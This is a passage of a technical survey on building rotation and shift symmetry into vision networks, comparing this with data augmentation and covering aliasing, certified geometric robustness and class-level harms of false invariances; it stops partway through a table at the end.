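*Rotation Equivariant Mamba for Vision Tasks* (2026) also found a smaller loss of accuracy from augmentation, using ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Its ordinary network, VMamba, reads an image as several sequences of patches. Training VMamba on rotations of up to 180 degrees in either direction lowered its accuracy on upright images from 87.96% to 86.50%. Its accuracy then ranged from 85.00% to 86.50% across the four quarter turns, so it had learned most of the invariance from augmentation. The equivariant version's accuracy stayed between 88.44% and 88.58%, whichever rotations it was trained on.

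On the full ImageNet, *REViT* (2026) reports a much larger difference. Its transformer, which is equivariant to quarter turns and flips, reached 79.3%, while an ordinary ViT-S of similar size reached 72.1% after training with rotations and flips. However, the ordinary ViT-S in Bökman and colleagues' comparison scored 80.4% with a well-tuned training recipe. The 7-point gap was therefore not measured against the best ordinary network of that size, but the 80.4% doesn't show that the ordinary network is better, because the training recipes differ.

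A network trained with augmentation usually processes each test image once, whereas a group-convolutional network computes responses for every orientation. *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate* (Adly, 2026), an exploratory single-author preprint, removes this difference. Its inputs are points in a ring around the origin, and a point at angle θ has label 1 if cos(nθ) is positive and 0 otherwise. The points with label 1 form n equal, evenly spaced sectors, so rotating a point by 1/n of a full turn does not change its correct label.

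Adly varied n from 1 to 12, flipped 5% of the labels at random and used a network with 1,185 weights. The invariant model applies orbit averaging to this network over the n rotated copies of a point. The augmented model also receives all n copies during training, but only one at test time. Adly then counted how many training examples each model needed to reach 80% accuracy.

In a replication run with three petals, the invariant model needed 50 examples to reach the target and the augmented model needed 3,200. With four or more petals, the augmented model never reached the target. When Adly also averaged the augmented model's outputs over the rotated copies at test time, it needed the same number of examples as the invariant model for every number of petals. The averaged model and the invariant model had identical accuracy after every pass through the data in all 245 pairs of runs compared.

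The match was exact because the two models perform the same calculation. Adly's augmented model, like the invariant model, averages its outputs over the copies before computing the loss, whereas ordinary augmentation computes a separate loss for each copy. Suppose the correct label is 1, a positive output means 1, and two copies give outputs of 5 and −1. The average is 2, which gives the correct label in Adly's training, although the second copy alone would give the wrong one.

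This also helps explain why the augmented model failed when it was given only one copy at test time. The experiment shows that orbit averaging can replace this simple kind of invariant model, but it doesn't measure how well ordinary augmentation works. Adly also notes that the identity doesn't extend to group-convolutional networks, which are equivariant in their inner layers.

The experiment was also meant to test the prediction that invariance reduces the number of training examples needed by a factor of n. In the main run, with 12 petals, the invariant model needed 400 examples and the unrestricted network needed 6,400, a factor of 16. Across all values of n, Adly estimated that the saving grows with n with a slope of 1.28 on logarithmic scales (95% interval 0.92 to 2.05), where the theory predicts a slope of 1.

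That interval treats the number of examples needed at each n as exact. A replication that also allowed for chance differences between runs gave an interval of −0.63 to 1.72, which includes the possibility of no saving. With a finer range of training-set sizes, the estimate was −0.82 and the interval ran from −4.82 to 1.71. Adly also adopted this measure only after a first look at the data. The results are consistent with the theory but provide little support for it.

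Another control used a wrong symmetry, averaging over the same number of copies but at 0.7 times the correct angle. The correct symmetry clearly did better than this one. The wrong symmetry also appeared to do worse than no symmetry, with an estimated slope of −0.77. That is plausible, but the interval from −1.93 to 1.48 includes zero.

*Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (Wang, 2026) trained small models on only part of the rotation group, such as orientations between 0 and 90 degrees, and tested them on the rest. The models predicted the next state of a simulated pushing task or a three-dimensional point cloud; they did not classify images. The equivariant model had the same error in every orientation. The ordinary model's error in the worst unseen orientation was 12.7 times its error in the orientations it was trained on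 in the two-dimensional task, and 17.2 times in the three-dimensional one (medians of five runs).

The experiment's design largely determines this result. Wang proves that an equivariant model must have the same error in every orientation if the task has the symmetry, whereas the ordinary model was trained without rotated examples. When the ordinary model was trained on the whole rotation group, the ratio fell to between 1.06 and 1.46. The equivariant model also had no advantage in the familiar orientations. In three dimensions its relative error was 0.43, where predicting no change would score 1. The experiment shows that built-in symmetry gives a model the same accuracy in unseen orientations as in familiar ones, whether that accuracy is high or low.

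### Does the advantage last with more data and computation?

Many researchers expect ordinary networks to catch up as data and computation grow, because they can learn a symmetry from examples. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) supports this view, finding that model size, data or training recipe can affect learned equivariance more than the architecture does. The two most detailed studies of how the advantage of building in a symmetry changes with scale come from physics and chemistry, and they reach different conclusions.

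*Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) compares an ordinary transformer with one that is equivariant to shifts, rotations and reflections in three dimensions. Each model is given the positions of 3 to 10 simulated solid objects at two moments as they fall and collide, and has to predict their positions at a third.

One experiment fixed the amount of computation and varied the number of distinct training examples by a factor of 100,000. With little data, the equivariant model far outperformed the ordinary one. The ordinary model matched it after training on randomly transformed copies for thousands of passes through the data. Data augmentation can therefore close the gap if training is long enough.

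In the second experiment by Brehmer and colleagues, the models had practically unlimited data and saw each example only once. Augmentation makes no difference in that case, yet the equivariant model's error was about half the ordinary model's at every compute budget from 10^16 to 10^19 operations. They describe this advantage as approximately constant. In their fitted curves, the ordinary model's error is about 2.3 times the equivariant model's at the smallest budget and 1.8 times at the largest, but the uncertainty is too large to show a real decline.

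These budgets are measured in arithmetic operations, and two models with the same budget could differ in training time by up to a factor of ten. According to the same fitted curves, ten times as much computation lowers the ordinary model's error by a factor of about 1.9, so the equivariant model would lose nearly all of its advantage if it ran ten times more slowly.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found an advantage that grows with scale. A neural force field predicts the energy of a molecule and the force on each atom, replacing a slow quantum-mechanical calculation. They trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million examples and fitted the error as proportional to C^(−γ), where C is the amount of computation. A larger γ means that the error falls faster:

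| Network | How it represents geometry | γ | Error left after ten times the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | relative positions, no rotation symmetry | 0.142 | 72% |
| EGNN | vectors that rotate with the molecule | 0.173 | 67% |
| GemNet-OC | distances and angles, which are invariant | 0.255 | 56% |
| eSEN | more detailed features that rotate with the molecule | 0.403 | 40% |

The networks with symmetry also improved faster when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured computation in GPU hours. This makes the result more useful in practice than one based only on counting operations.

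Augmentation didn't remove the difference between the unconstrained network and eSEN. When Ngo and Ravanbakhsh used only 1% of the data for 100 passes, augmentation kept the unconstrained network from overfitting and restored its γ of about 0.14, but the gap to eSEN continued to grow. Averaging over rotated copies at test time lowered the error by a fixed factor without changing γ. Adding a penalty for violating the symmetry didn't change γ either, and training took about six times as much computation because each example came with five rotated copies.

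It is less clear that symmetry causes the differences in γ. Three of the four networks have rotational symmetry, yet their values run from 0.173 to 0.403, a much wider range than the gap between the unconstrained network and EGNN. The networks also differ in how many atoms they combine when passing information (four in GemNet-OC). Stronger evidence comes from a test within eSEN, in which more detailed rotating features increased γ. But every version in that test has the symmetry, so the result is more direct evidence for richer geometric features than for symmetry itself.

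Brehmer and colleagues compared two transformers of similar structure, which better isolates the effect of symmetry. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh tested more kinds of network and measured actual training time. They say the two tasks are not directly comparable, so each study may be right about its own task. Both studies found that the model with symmetry had the lower error when the models were given the same large amount of computation.

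Symmetry should be less valuable in image recognition than in either of those tasks. The laws of physics have no preferred direction once a model treats gravity as part of the input, so the symmetry holds exactly for every example. Photographs usually have a top and a bottom, and their orientation can help identify what they show. The physical models must also predict positions or forces that rotate with the input, and do so for every angle in three dimensions. An image classifier returns a single label, and the networks in the ImageNet experiments respect only two, four or eight transformations.

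The image studies suggest that building in invariance helps less as the training data grows and more as the network grows. In Hölzl and colleagues' experiments, the advantage shrank with larger training sets and reversed after pre-training. In Bökman and colleagues' experiments, the loss of accuracy from mirror symmetry nearly disappeared in the largest networks, and the gain in speed tended to increase with size. Larger octic networks also save more time. None of these studies trained networks on more than ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs, so they don't show whether either trend continues on the much larger collections that companies use for pre-training.

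## How invariant are trained networks, and what can be proved?

Most trained convolutional networks are not shift invariant, and moving a photograph by one pixel can change their prediction. A convolutional layer's output shifts with its input, and global pooling then removes the shift, but these networks also contain layers that lower the resolution, and those layers break the invariance.

### How downsampling breaks shift invariance

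Max-pooling with stride 2 divides a row of values into pairs and keeps the larger value of each pair. It turns 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 into 0 1 0 1. Shifting the row one place, with wrap-around, gives 0 1 1 0 0 1 1 0, which becomes 1 1 1 1. The mean of the output rises from 0.5 to 1, so global average pooling cannot remove the difference.

We can see the cause by splitting the layer into two steps. The first takes the maximum of each value and its right-hand neighbour at every position, which gives 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1. This step is equivariant. The second step keeps every second value. Depending on the shift, it keeps either the first, third, fifth and seventh values (0 1 0 1) or the other four (1 1 1 1). Only an even shift keeps the same values. For example, shifting the original row by two places gives 1 0 1 0, the first output moved by one place.

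A deep network repeats this step several times. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, report a combined factor of 60 for InceptionResNetV2, a large convolutional network. Exact invariance therefore holds only for shifts by multiples of 60 pixels in both directions, or one shift in 3,600.

Engineers call this effect aliasing. According to the sampling theorem, samples determine a signal only if the sampling rate is at least twice the signal's highest frequency. The row 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 varies too quickly for every second value to represent it. Azulay and Weiss prove that if a feature map satisfies the theorem's condition, its sum over the sampled positions does not change when the image shifts.

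Image borders are a second cause. When a camera turns slightly, a column of pixels leaves the picture on one side and a new column enters on the other, so the shift does not wrap around. Convolutional layers also usually pad the picture with zeros, which gives features near the edge different values from the same features in the middle.

Vision transformers have both problems, since cutting an image into patches amounts to a stride of 14 or 16 pixels. Because of their position encodings, the numbers that mark each patch's place, even a shift by exactly one patch changes the values that enter the first attention layer. *What DINO saw* (2026) measured how much this matters for a DINOv2 transformer with a simple segmentation classifier on top:

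| Overlap score | Original | Wrap-around shift | Upside down | Quarter turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.762 | 0.760 | 0.476 | 0.456 |
| No position encoding | 0.757 | 0.757 | 0.482 | 0.436 |

The classifier had largely learned to ignore the encoding, so the shift did little harm. According to the paper, the harm would probably be greater where there is little or no data to train such a classifier, as in materials science. Removing the encoding hardly reduced the networks' sensitivity to flips and rotations, which probably comes more from the learned filters and the upright photographs used in training.

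### One-pixel shifts, 2018 to 2025

Azulay and Weiss tested six ImageNet networks on 1,000 photographs and counted how often a one-pixel change altered the top answer. When they cropped the photographs as in training and moved the crop by one pixel, 5% to 14% of the answers changed in the five networks they tabulate. When they shrank the photographs to about 100 pixels and moved them by one pixel on a black background, up to about 30% changed. They also recorded the average change in the probability of the original answer, because an answer can change when two classes are almost tied. This average reached 0.09 on the black background, so near-ties do not explain all the changed answers.

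These networks had trained on randomly shifted and resized crops. To find out why this augmentation had not made them invariant, Azulay and Weiss compared each test photograph with the ten most similar training photographs. The networks almost never changed their label for the most typical photographs, but they changed it nearly 30% of the time for the least typical ones, even with the ordinary crop. ImageNet photographs tend to show the subject in the centre at a familiar size. For example, nearly all the pictures of Tibetan terriers are close-ups of the face. A network can fit such data by becoming invariant only for pictures that resemble them. Moskalev and colleagues likewise found that learned invariance weakens on unfamiliar inputs.

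Two later approaches promised to fix the problem, one through much larger training sets and the other through layers designed to avoid aliasing. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, tested both with realistic shifts, in which a 224-pixel crop moves inside a 256-pixel photograph. OpenCLIP, which learned from two billion captioned images, and DINOv2 represent the first approach. AFC, a convolutional network with exact invariance to wrap-around shifts, represents the second. All figures are percentages, for one-pixel shifts:

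| Model | Accuracy | Same label, random shift | Same label, worst shift | Same nearest image, worst shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 94.5 | 86.5 | 46.3 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.5 | 97.9 | 94.4 | 65.6 |
| OpenCLIP | 69.3 | 94.4 | 85.4 | 57.0 |
| DINOv2 | 84.1 | 97.6 | 93.5 | 62.4 |
| AFC | 74.9 | 99.1 | 97.3 | 89.8 |

The last column concerns the network's internal representation. Shifman and Weiss used this representation to find the most similar picture to each photograph among 1,300 of the same class, then checked whether some one-pixel shift of the photograph changed the match. It did for 43% of the photographs with OpenCLIP and 38% with DINOv2, hence their headline figure of about 40%. For AFC, they report 11% in the summary, but the table implies 10%.

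This test is strict because pictures of the same class can be almost equally similar to the original, so a small change in the representation may be enough to swap them. The worst one-pixel shift changed DINOv2's label for only 6.5% of the photographs and AFC's for 2.7%. When the shift could be up to nine pixels, the worst case changed 16% of DINOv2's labels. The label figures matter more to someone using the network as a classifier, and the representation figures matter more to someone building another system on top of it.

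Later measurements on other networks gave similar results. In *Alias-Free ViT* (2025), a random wrap-around shift changed 16% of the answers of XCiT-Nano, a small vision transformer. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) examined Gemma-3, a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. Shifting an image left the internal representations of the 4-billion-weight version very similar, with scores between 0.93 and 0.996 for five ways of extracting them, but the paper also records shifts that changed a model's answer.

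An object's size, as well as its position, can affect a network's prediction. In *Local Scale Equivariance with Latent Deep Equilibrium Canonicalizer*, Rahman, Yang and colleagues (2025) resized a dog in a photograph without changing the background, and the probability that a Swin transformer gave to the correct class varied widely.

### Can vision-language models judge a rotation?

*Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (Qiu, Meurer and colleagues, 2026) measured how similar an encoder's representation of a character stays as the character rotates. Similarity was high up to about 30 degrees, then fell for all four encoders tested, most steeply for DINOv2.

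They then showed pairs of pictures to complete vision-language models and asked whether rotating the first could produce the second. The table gives the percentage of truly rotated pairs that each model recognized:

| | GPT-5.2 | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Qwen3-VL-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 99 | 85 | 29 |
| Sketches of objects | 85 | 73 | 6 |
| Handwritten characters from 50 scripts | 70 | 55 | 14 |
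| Times New Roman letters | 53 | 79 | 32 |

Qiu and colleagues conclude that the models rely on recognizing familiar objects rather than on comparing shapes. The results for photographs and sketches support this, because both were rotated by the same angles (90, 180 and 270 degrees). The comparison with letters is weaker evidence, because the letters were rotated by 10 to 90 degrees instead. Familiarity can't explain everything, since GPT-5.2 did worse on Times New Roman than on scripts that include very rare ones.

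This experiment tests whether a model can judge a rotation, not whether it classifies a rotated picture correctly. GPT-5.2 might name a rotated letter correctly and still fail to identify it as a rotated copy. OpenAI and Google have since released newer models, which may do better.

*RotBench* (Niu, Cho and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can identify if a photograph has been rotated by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. A perfectly rotation-invariant model would fail this test because it would give the same answer for all four orientations. GPT-4o correctly identified 99% of upright photographs and 93% of upside-down ones, but only 69% of those turned by 90 degrees and 19% of those turned by 270. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini-2.5-Pro could not reliably tell the two sideways orientations apart either, while human evaluators averaged above 97%. These models are therefore not invariant to rotation, but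 they cannot reliably identify it either.

A model can also be consistent but inaccurate, so a consistency score is only informative alongside an accuracy score. *Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 vision-language models on naming objects from 90 classes at different positions, sizes and angles. Across orientations, Phi3-Vision had a robustness score of 100 out of 100 but an accuracy of 1.8%, barely above the 1.1% expected from guessing. GPT-4o had the same robustness score with 29.8% accuracy.

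### Measures that look inside the network

Counting changed answers requires choosing the size of the shift. The Lie derivative avoids this choice by measuring the response to an infinitely small transformation. If g_t is, for example, a rotation by the angle t, then for an output that should stay the same it is:

Lf(x) = d f(g_t x)/dt, at t = 0

For a feature map that should move with the image, the program first moves the output back by the same amount, so the derivative is again zero for an exactly equivariant layer. The chain rule splits the total into one contribution per layer, which helps locate the layers that break the symmetry. For an invariant output, tangent prop penalizes this same derivative, which covers only small transformations.

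The subspace scores of Lin and colleagues compare a layer's features for a set of images with its features for transformed copies. The method first keeps the main patterns that together explain 99% of the variation in each set of features. It then finds pairs of patterns, one from each set, that correlate as strongly as possible. The equivariance score is the average correlation of these pairs. The invariance score also requires the two patterns in a pair to occupy the same places in the feature map.

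Lin and colleagues checked their equivariance and invariance scores on features they had transformed themselves. Unchanged features scored close to 1 on both. Shifted, rotated and resized features kept an equivariance score above 0.85 but lost most of their invariance score, and random features scored near 0 on both. In a trained ResNet-18, the equivariance score started at about 0.95 in the early layers and fell with depth, while the invariance score rose from 0.11 to 0.34. Both scores settled within the first ten passes through the training data.

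The equivariance score allows any linear relation between the two sets of features, so it shows that the layer has kept the information, but not that the feature map moves as the designer intended.

### Repairs and what they leave unsolved

The standard cure for aliasing is a low-pass filter, which blurs the signal before the network drops values. As Azulay and Weiss report, Zhang (2019) applied this to max-pooling by taking the maximum at every position, blurring the result and only then keeping every second value. With blur weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, the row from the pooling example gives:

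| | Original | Shifted by one | Means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary max-pooling | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.5 and 1 |
| With blur | 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | 0.75 and 0.75 |
| With blur, then subtracting 0.8 and applying a ReLU | 0, 0.2, 0, 0.2 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.1 and 0 |

The blur makes the means equal because its middle weight equals the sum of the outer two, so each value contributes equally to the odd and the even positions. In the last row, the ReLU creates new high frequencies after the blur, and the means differ again. Whether this happens depends on the trained weights, so blurring gives no guarantee for a non-linear network.

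In Azulay and Weiss' tests, the blurred networks' predictions still changed for about 15% of small pictures on a black background and up to 20% of atypical crops. More augmentation helped mainly with pictures prepared the same way as the augmented ones. A network without downsampling was exactly invariant on CIFAR-10 and about as accurate as an ordinary one (80%). The computation required rises steeply for larger images. In a network that normally halves the resolution five times, the last layers would have to process 1,024 times as many positions.

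Adaptive sampling keeps the downsampling but lets the content decide which values survive. In the pooling example, the layer could always keep whichever half of the values has the larger sum. It would then return 1 1 1 1 for both rows. Alias-free layers instead limit the high frequencies that non-linear functions create, for example by applying the function on a finer grid and filtering the result. *Alias-Free ViT* compares the two on XCiT-Nano, with wrap-around shifts and all figures in percent:

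| Version | Accuracy | Same label, whole-pixel shift | Same label, half-pixel shift | Accuracy at the worst half-pixel-grid shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.4 | 83.7 | 82.0 | 52.9 |
| Adaptive sampling | 68.4 | 100.0 | 87.5 | 62.9 |
| Alias-free | 70.5 | 99.2 | 98.7 | 69.5 |

Adaptive sampling is exact only for whole-pixel shifts, because a half-pixel shift changes the pixel values as well as their positions. Cameras don't move in whole pixels, so the alias-free version is more useful, and it loses no accuracy here. AFC is still weak at the image border. Its output never changes under a whole-pixel shift that wraps around, but Shifman and Weiss could still change 2.7% of its labels by bringing one new row or column of pixels into the image.

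To deal with the border, Shifman and Weiss propose scoring every possible crop with a fixed formula and passing only the highest-scoring one to the network. After a small shift, the same crop usually scores highest again, so the network receives exactly the same pixels. Even a random formula works, as long as it depends only on the pixels inside the crop. With such a formula, the worst one-pixel shift changed DINOv2's label for 1.3% of the photographs instead of 6.5%, and accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.7%. The label can still change if the shift moves the chosen crop out of the picture or brings in a higher-scoring one.

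### Exact invariance by construction

Measurements cover only the shifts and photographs tested, but a proof can cover every transformation in a set. The strongest proofs follow from the architecture. A network that uses stride-1 convolution throughout and global pooling is provably invariant to wrap-around shifts, and group convolution provides the same guarantee for quarter turns and flips. These guarantees hold for every possible image, so images don't need to be checked individually.

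However, every layer has to respect the transformation on the pixel grid. Suppose a layer keeps every second value in a row, starting with the first. In a row of four, it keeps the first and third values, but after a mirror flip it keeps what were the fourth and second. In a row of five, it keeps the same three values with or without the flip. A rotation-invariant design can therefore lose its guarantee if the image size is unsuitable. Rounding can also cause tiny differences, because a computer may add the same numbers in a different order.

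The proof guarantees equal answers, not correct ones, and it doesn't extend to a 10-degree tilt.

### Bounds over a range of angles

A tilt between −10 and 10 degrees has infinitely many possible angles, so a program can't test them all. DeepG, a method published in 2019, instead bounds the brightness of each pixel over the whole range. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, describe how it works:

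1. For each pixel of the rotated picture, the program finds the matching point in the original and interpolates between the four nearest pixels. This gives the pixel's brightness as a function of the angle.
2. It calculates the brightness at a number of sample angles and fits one straight line below these values and another above them.
3. The true curve may cross a line between two samples, so the program calculates the fastest rate at which the gap between curve and line can change. If this rate is 0.5 per degree and the program checks the middle of every 0.1-degree interval, the gap can't be more than 0.025 smaller anywhere else in the interval. Moving the line by the resulting margin makes it valid for every angle.
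4. A second program, the verifier, passes the lines for all pixels through the network. If the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class, the label is certified for the whole range.

The guarantee is deterministic and includes the effects of interpolation, but it applies to one photograph at a time. A failure to certify does not prove that the network makes a mistake, because the space between the lines also contains pictures that no rotation can produce, and the network may fail only on those.

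Bounds are tighter over shorter ranges, so programs split the range and certify each part separately. On handwritten digits from MNIST, Cohen and colleagues used 6-degree parts to certify 86% of the images for rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction, and 1-degree parts to certify 98%. Their version, Super-DeepG, replaces DeepG's slow optimization steps with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate for all pixels at once. It took 0.40 seconds per digit, compared with 211 for DeepG, but part of this speedup comes from the hardware, because DeepG ran on an ordinary processor.

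| Data set | Rotation | Accuracy without rotation | Certified | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ±30° | 98% | 98% | 0.40 |
| CIFAR-10 | ±10° | 74% | 65% | 1.90 |
| CIFAR-10, trained for certification | ±10° | 80.5% | 63.1% | 0.97 |
| TinyImageNet, trained for certification | ±5° | 26.0% | 13.0% | 1.28 |

The first two rows use 100 test images each, so the 65% is uncertain by about nine percentage points. On TinyImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes), Super-DeepG certified 18% of 100 images for a network without special training. The certified share is close to the ordinary accuracy for digits but only half of it in the last row, even though that row covers a much smaller range of angles.

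### Camera movement and traffic signs

Rotating a picture in its own plane covers only one way in which a camera can move. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, extend the method to changes of viewpoint, provided the object is flat, nothing blocks the view and the camera's lens distortion is known. Any two views of a flat object are then related by a homography, a perspective distortion with an exact formula. If the camera turns sideways by an angle ψ, the pixel in column u of the new picture comes from column u₀ of the old one:

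u₀ = c + f · (f sin ψ + (u − c) cos ψ) / (f cos ψ − (u − c) sin ψ)

Here c is the middle column and f is the focal length in pixels. With f = 100 and a turn of 5 degrees, a pixel in the middle column takes its value from 8.7 columns to its right, and a pixel 20 columns right of the middle takes its value from 9.3 columns to its right. The difference is the perspective distortion, which a plain shift would not reproduce. The bounds become useless if the denominator can reach zero, but Durand and colleagues found that this happens only for turns of at least 72 degrees.

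They certified networks from an annual verification competition on 100 images from each of three data sets, including the German traffic signs:

| Camera movement | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roll (tilting the picture), 0–5° | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Pitch (turning up or down), 0–5° | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Yaw (turning left or right), 0–5° | 25% | 7% | 0% |
| Moving up to 1 m, three directions | 50–73% | 21–83% | 0% |

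The zeros mean that no one can claim a proof that these sign recognizers withstand camera movement. They do not prove that the recognizers fail whenever the camera moves. In 178 cases, the verifier timed out, and its average running time was about 5,300 seconds, compared with 8 for MNIST. In the other cases, it may have found a failure only among pictures that no camera movement can produce. Filling the edges with mirrored image content left the traffic-sign results unchanged, so black borders do not explain the zeros.

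The certified share also depends on how the program divides the range of rotations. For MNIST, it fell from 76% for rotations of up to 1 degree to 25% for up to 5 degrees and 0% for up to 10. Durand and colleagues note that verification researchers usually address this drop by splitting the range. Cohen and colleagues' much higher figure for digits comes from splitting the range, although they also used different networks.

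Results were similarly weak for a classifier designed to help a pilot decide whether to continue a landing by detecting whether a runway is visible. Durand and colleagues could certify only 16% of the test images for camera movements of 10 cm and 1% for rotations of 1 degree. The network was not trained for robustness, so these figures are a baseline rather than the best achievable.

### Randomized smoothing

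Deterministic verifiers must propagate bounds through every layer, which limits the size of the networks they can handle. Randomized smoothing needs only the network's predictions. It applies many random transformations to the input, for example shifts drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and returns the most frequent prediction. Transformation-specific smoothing (TSS) is the best-known version for geometric transformations.

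Suppose the network gives the correct answer with probability p under these random shifts. If somebody first shifts the photograph by a distance δ, the whole distribution of shifts moves by δ. In the worst case, the probability of the correct answer then falls to:

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − δ/σ)

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The correct answer keeps its majority as long as this value exceeds 1/2, that is, as long as δ is smaller than σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

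The program has to estimate p from a finite number of runs. If the network gives the same answer in all of 100 runs, p is at least 0.933 with 99.9% confidence, and for σ = 2 pixels the certificate covers shifts of up to 3.0 pixels. With 1,000 identical answers, it covers shifts of up to 4.9 pixels. The guarantee therefore holds only with a chosen probability, and it applies to the majority vote, not to a single run of the network. Each photograph requires hundreds or thousands of runs.

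The formula assumes that two successive transformations add up exactly, as whole-pixel shifts with wrap-around do. Rotations don't add up exactly because each one interpolates the pixels again. TSS therefore bounds the interpolation error between sampled angles and adds random noise to the pixels so that the guarantee holds despite this error. Cohen and colleagues exclude smoothing from their comparison because they require a deterministic guarantee. For camera movement, Durand and colleagues point out that existing smoothing methods need a three-dimensional point cloud of the scene. Their own method instead assumes that the object is flat.

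## When does an invariance do harm?

An invariance does harm when it is false, meaning that it forces a model to give the same label to inputs whose correct labels differ. For example, a model built to be invariant to half turns must give a 6 and a 9 the same label. Training can also produce an unintended, excessive invariance, where the model learns to ignore a change that matters. A designer can find a false invariance by studying the task, but can find an excessive one only by testing the trained model.

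### Orbits with more than one correct label

If an orbit contains two correct labels with frequencies of 70% and 30%, an invariant classifier does best by always giving the more frequent one, and it is still wrong on at least 30% of the inputs from that orbit. More data or a larger network can't lower this figure. Over all orbits, the unavoidable error is:

Σ P(orbit) · (1 − share of the most frequent label in that orbit)

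Mirroring a "keep left" sign turns it into "keep right". Suppose a country has seven "keep right" signs for every three "keep left" signs. A classifier that is invariant to mirror flips does best by answering "keep right" for both, so it gets every "keep left" sign wrong. If the two types make up 4% of all signs, this adds only 1.2 percentage points to the overall error rate.

The bound is weaker for handwritten digits. Many people write the 9 with a straight stem and the 6 with a curved one, so a rotated 6 often differs slightly from a 9. When it does, the two digits belong to different orbits, and an invariant classifier could distinguish them.

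Augmentation with a false invariance causes the same mistakes in a different way. If we flip half of the training pictures at random and keep their labels, 70% of the left-pointing arrows are labeled "keep right", and so are 70% of the right-pointing ones. The network could still separate the two signs, but training on these labels teaches it not to. Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022) prove more generally, in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, that if a transformation changes correct labels and the network fits the augmented examples perfectly, the function it learns must differ from the true one.

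When flipping a picture changes its correct label, the fix is to change the label too. A flipped "keep left" sign becomes a training example for "keep right". The network then learns an equivariance, in which flipping the input swaps the two outputs, and each class gains examples from the other.

### When a partly false invariance still pays

A slightly false invariance can still lower the error when data are scarce. Take the 512 black-and-white images of 3×3 pixels again, and suppose that in 12 of the 120 orbits of four, one image has a different label from the other three. An invariant classifier then misclassifies at least 12 of the 512 images, or 2.3%.

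Two programs store labels and guess when they have none. One stores a label for each image, and the other stores the most frequent label seen in each orbit. After 320 random draws, the first has an expected error of about 27% and the second about 8%. Their expected errors are equal after about 1,500 draws. After that, the first program's error keeps falling towards zero, while the second's stays above 2.3%.

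Petrache and Trivedi (2023), in *Approximation-Generalization Trade-offs under (Approximate) Group Equivariance*, prove a bound with the same two competing parts. They describe a set of models by two numbers. The first, λ, is the share of the group's transformations that the models respect. The second, ε, is the largest change in the loss that any of those transformations may cause. Partial equivariance means that the models respect only some of the transformations, and approximate equivariance means that they respect all of them up to a small ε. For a large enough sample, the part of the bound that depends on these choices is:

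2ε + (max(Cλ^(1/d) − ε, 0))² + C₁/√(nλ)

Here n is the number of examples, d is the dimension of the group, and C is larger when the correct answer changes quickly under the transformations. The squared term grows with λ and bounds the approximation error, which comes from having no suitable function in the hypothesis space. The last term shrinks as λ grows and bounds the gap between training and test error.

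With ε = 0, the bound has a single minimum. Petrache and Trivedi illustrate it with C = C₁ = 0.04 and a million examples. If d = 1, the λ that minimizes the bound is about 0.13. With 10,000 examples it would be about 0.33, so a designer with less data should impose more symmetry. These constants are illustrative, and the λ that minimizes an upper bound need not minimize the error. Petrache and Trivedi don't expect the optimum to be sharp at this level of generality.

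Their bound on the gap between training and test error holds whether or not the data have the symmetry. A false invariance can therefore narrow this gap as a true one does, so a small gap is not evidence that the invariance is correct. Adly's wrong-symmetry control also gives tentative evidence that a false invariance can be worse than none, although the uncertainty is large.

### Harm to particular classes

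A transformation can preserve the label for most classes but not for a few. Designers can miss this harm because they usually choose an augmentation by its effect on average accuracy. Balestriero and colleagues studied random cropping, which trains a network on a random part of each photograph, enlarged to full size. Cropping teaches the network to give the same answer whichever part of an object is visible.

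Researchers trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet and lowered the minimum crop size in steps from 100% of the photograph to 8%, training 20 networks at each setting. Average accuracy rose, but accuracy on "barn spider" fell from 68% to 46%, and on "academic gown" from 62% to 40%.

A statistical test for each class shows a more modest effect. For 2.6% of the 1,000 classes, the test found with 99% confidence that cropping failed to raise accuracy. Chance alone could produce at most about 1%, so the effect is real for this network. For a small vision transformer, the figure was 0.7%, which chance could explain.

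The harm can carry over to a new task. Balestriero and colleagues froze the ImageNet networks and trained only a final linear classifier on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs with 10,000 classes. Cropping during the original training lowered accuracy on one class from 70% to 30%. A designer who downloads a pre-trained network may therefore inherit a false invariance that someone else chose for another purpose.

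Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, explain how the harm arises. A tight crop of a car may show only a wheel but keep the label "car". The network then learns to label wheels "car", and accuracy on the class "wheel" falls. Augmentation therefore often lowers accuracy on a different class from the one whose images it spoils.

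This explains why an obvious remedy failed. Balestriero and colleagues had switched off cropping for the classes that lost accuracy, which made those classes worse. Kirichenko and colleagues instead used milder cropping for the 50 classes that attracted the most additional wrong answers. All figures are accuracies in percent:

| Cropping during training | All classes | 50 most harmed classes | Other 950 classes |
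|---|---|---|---|
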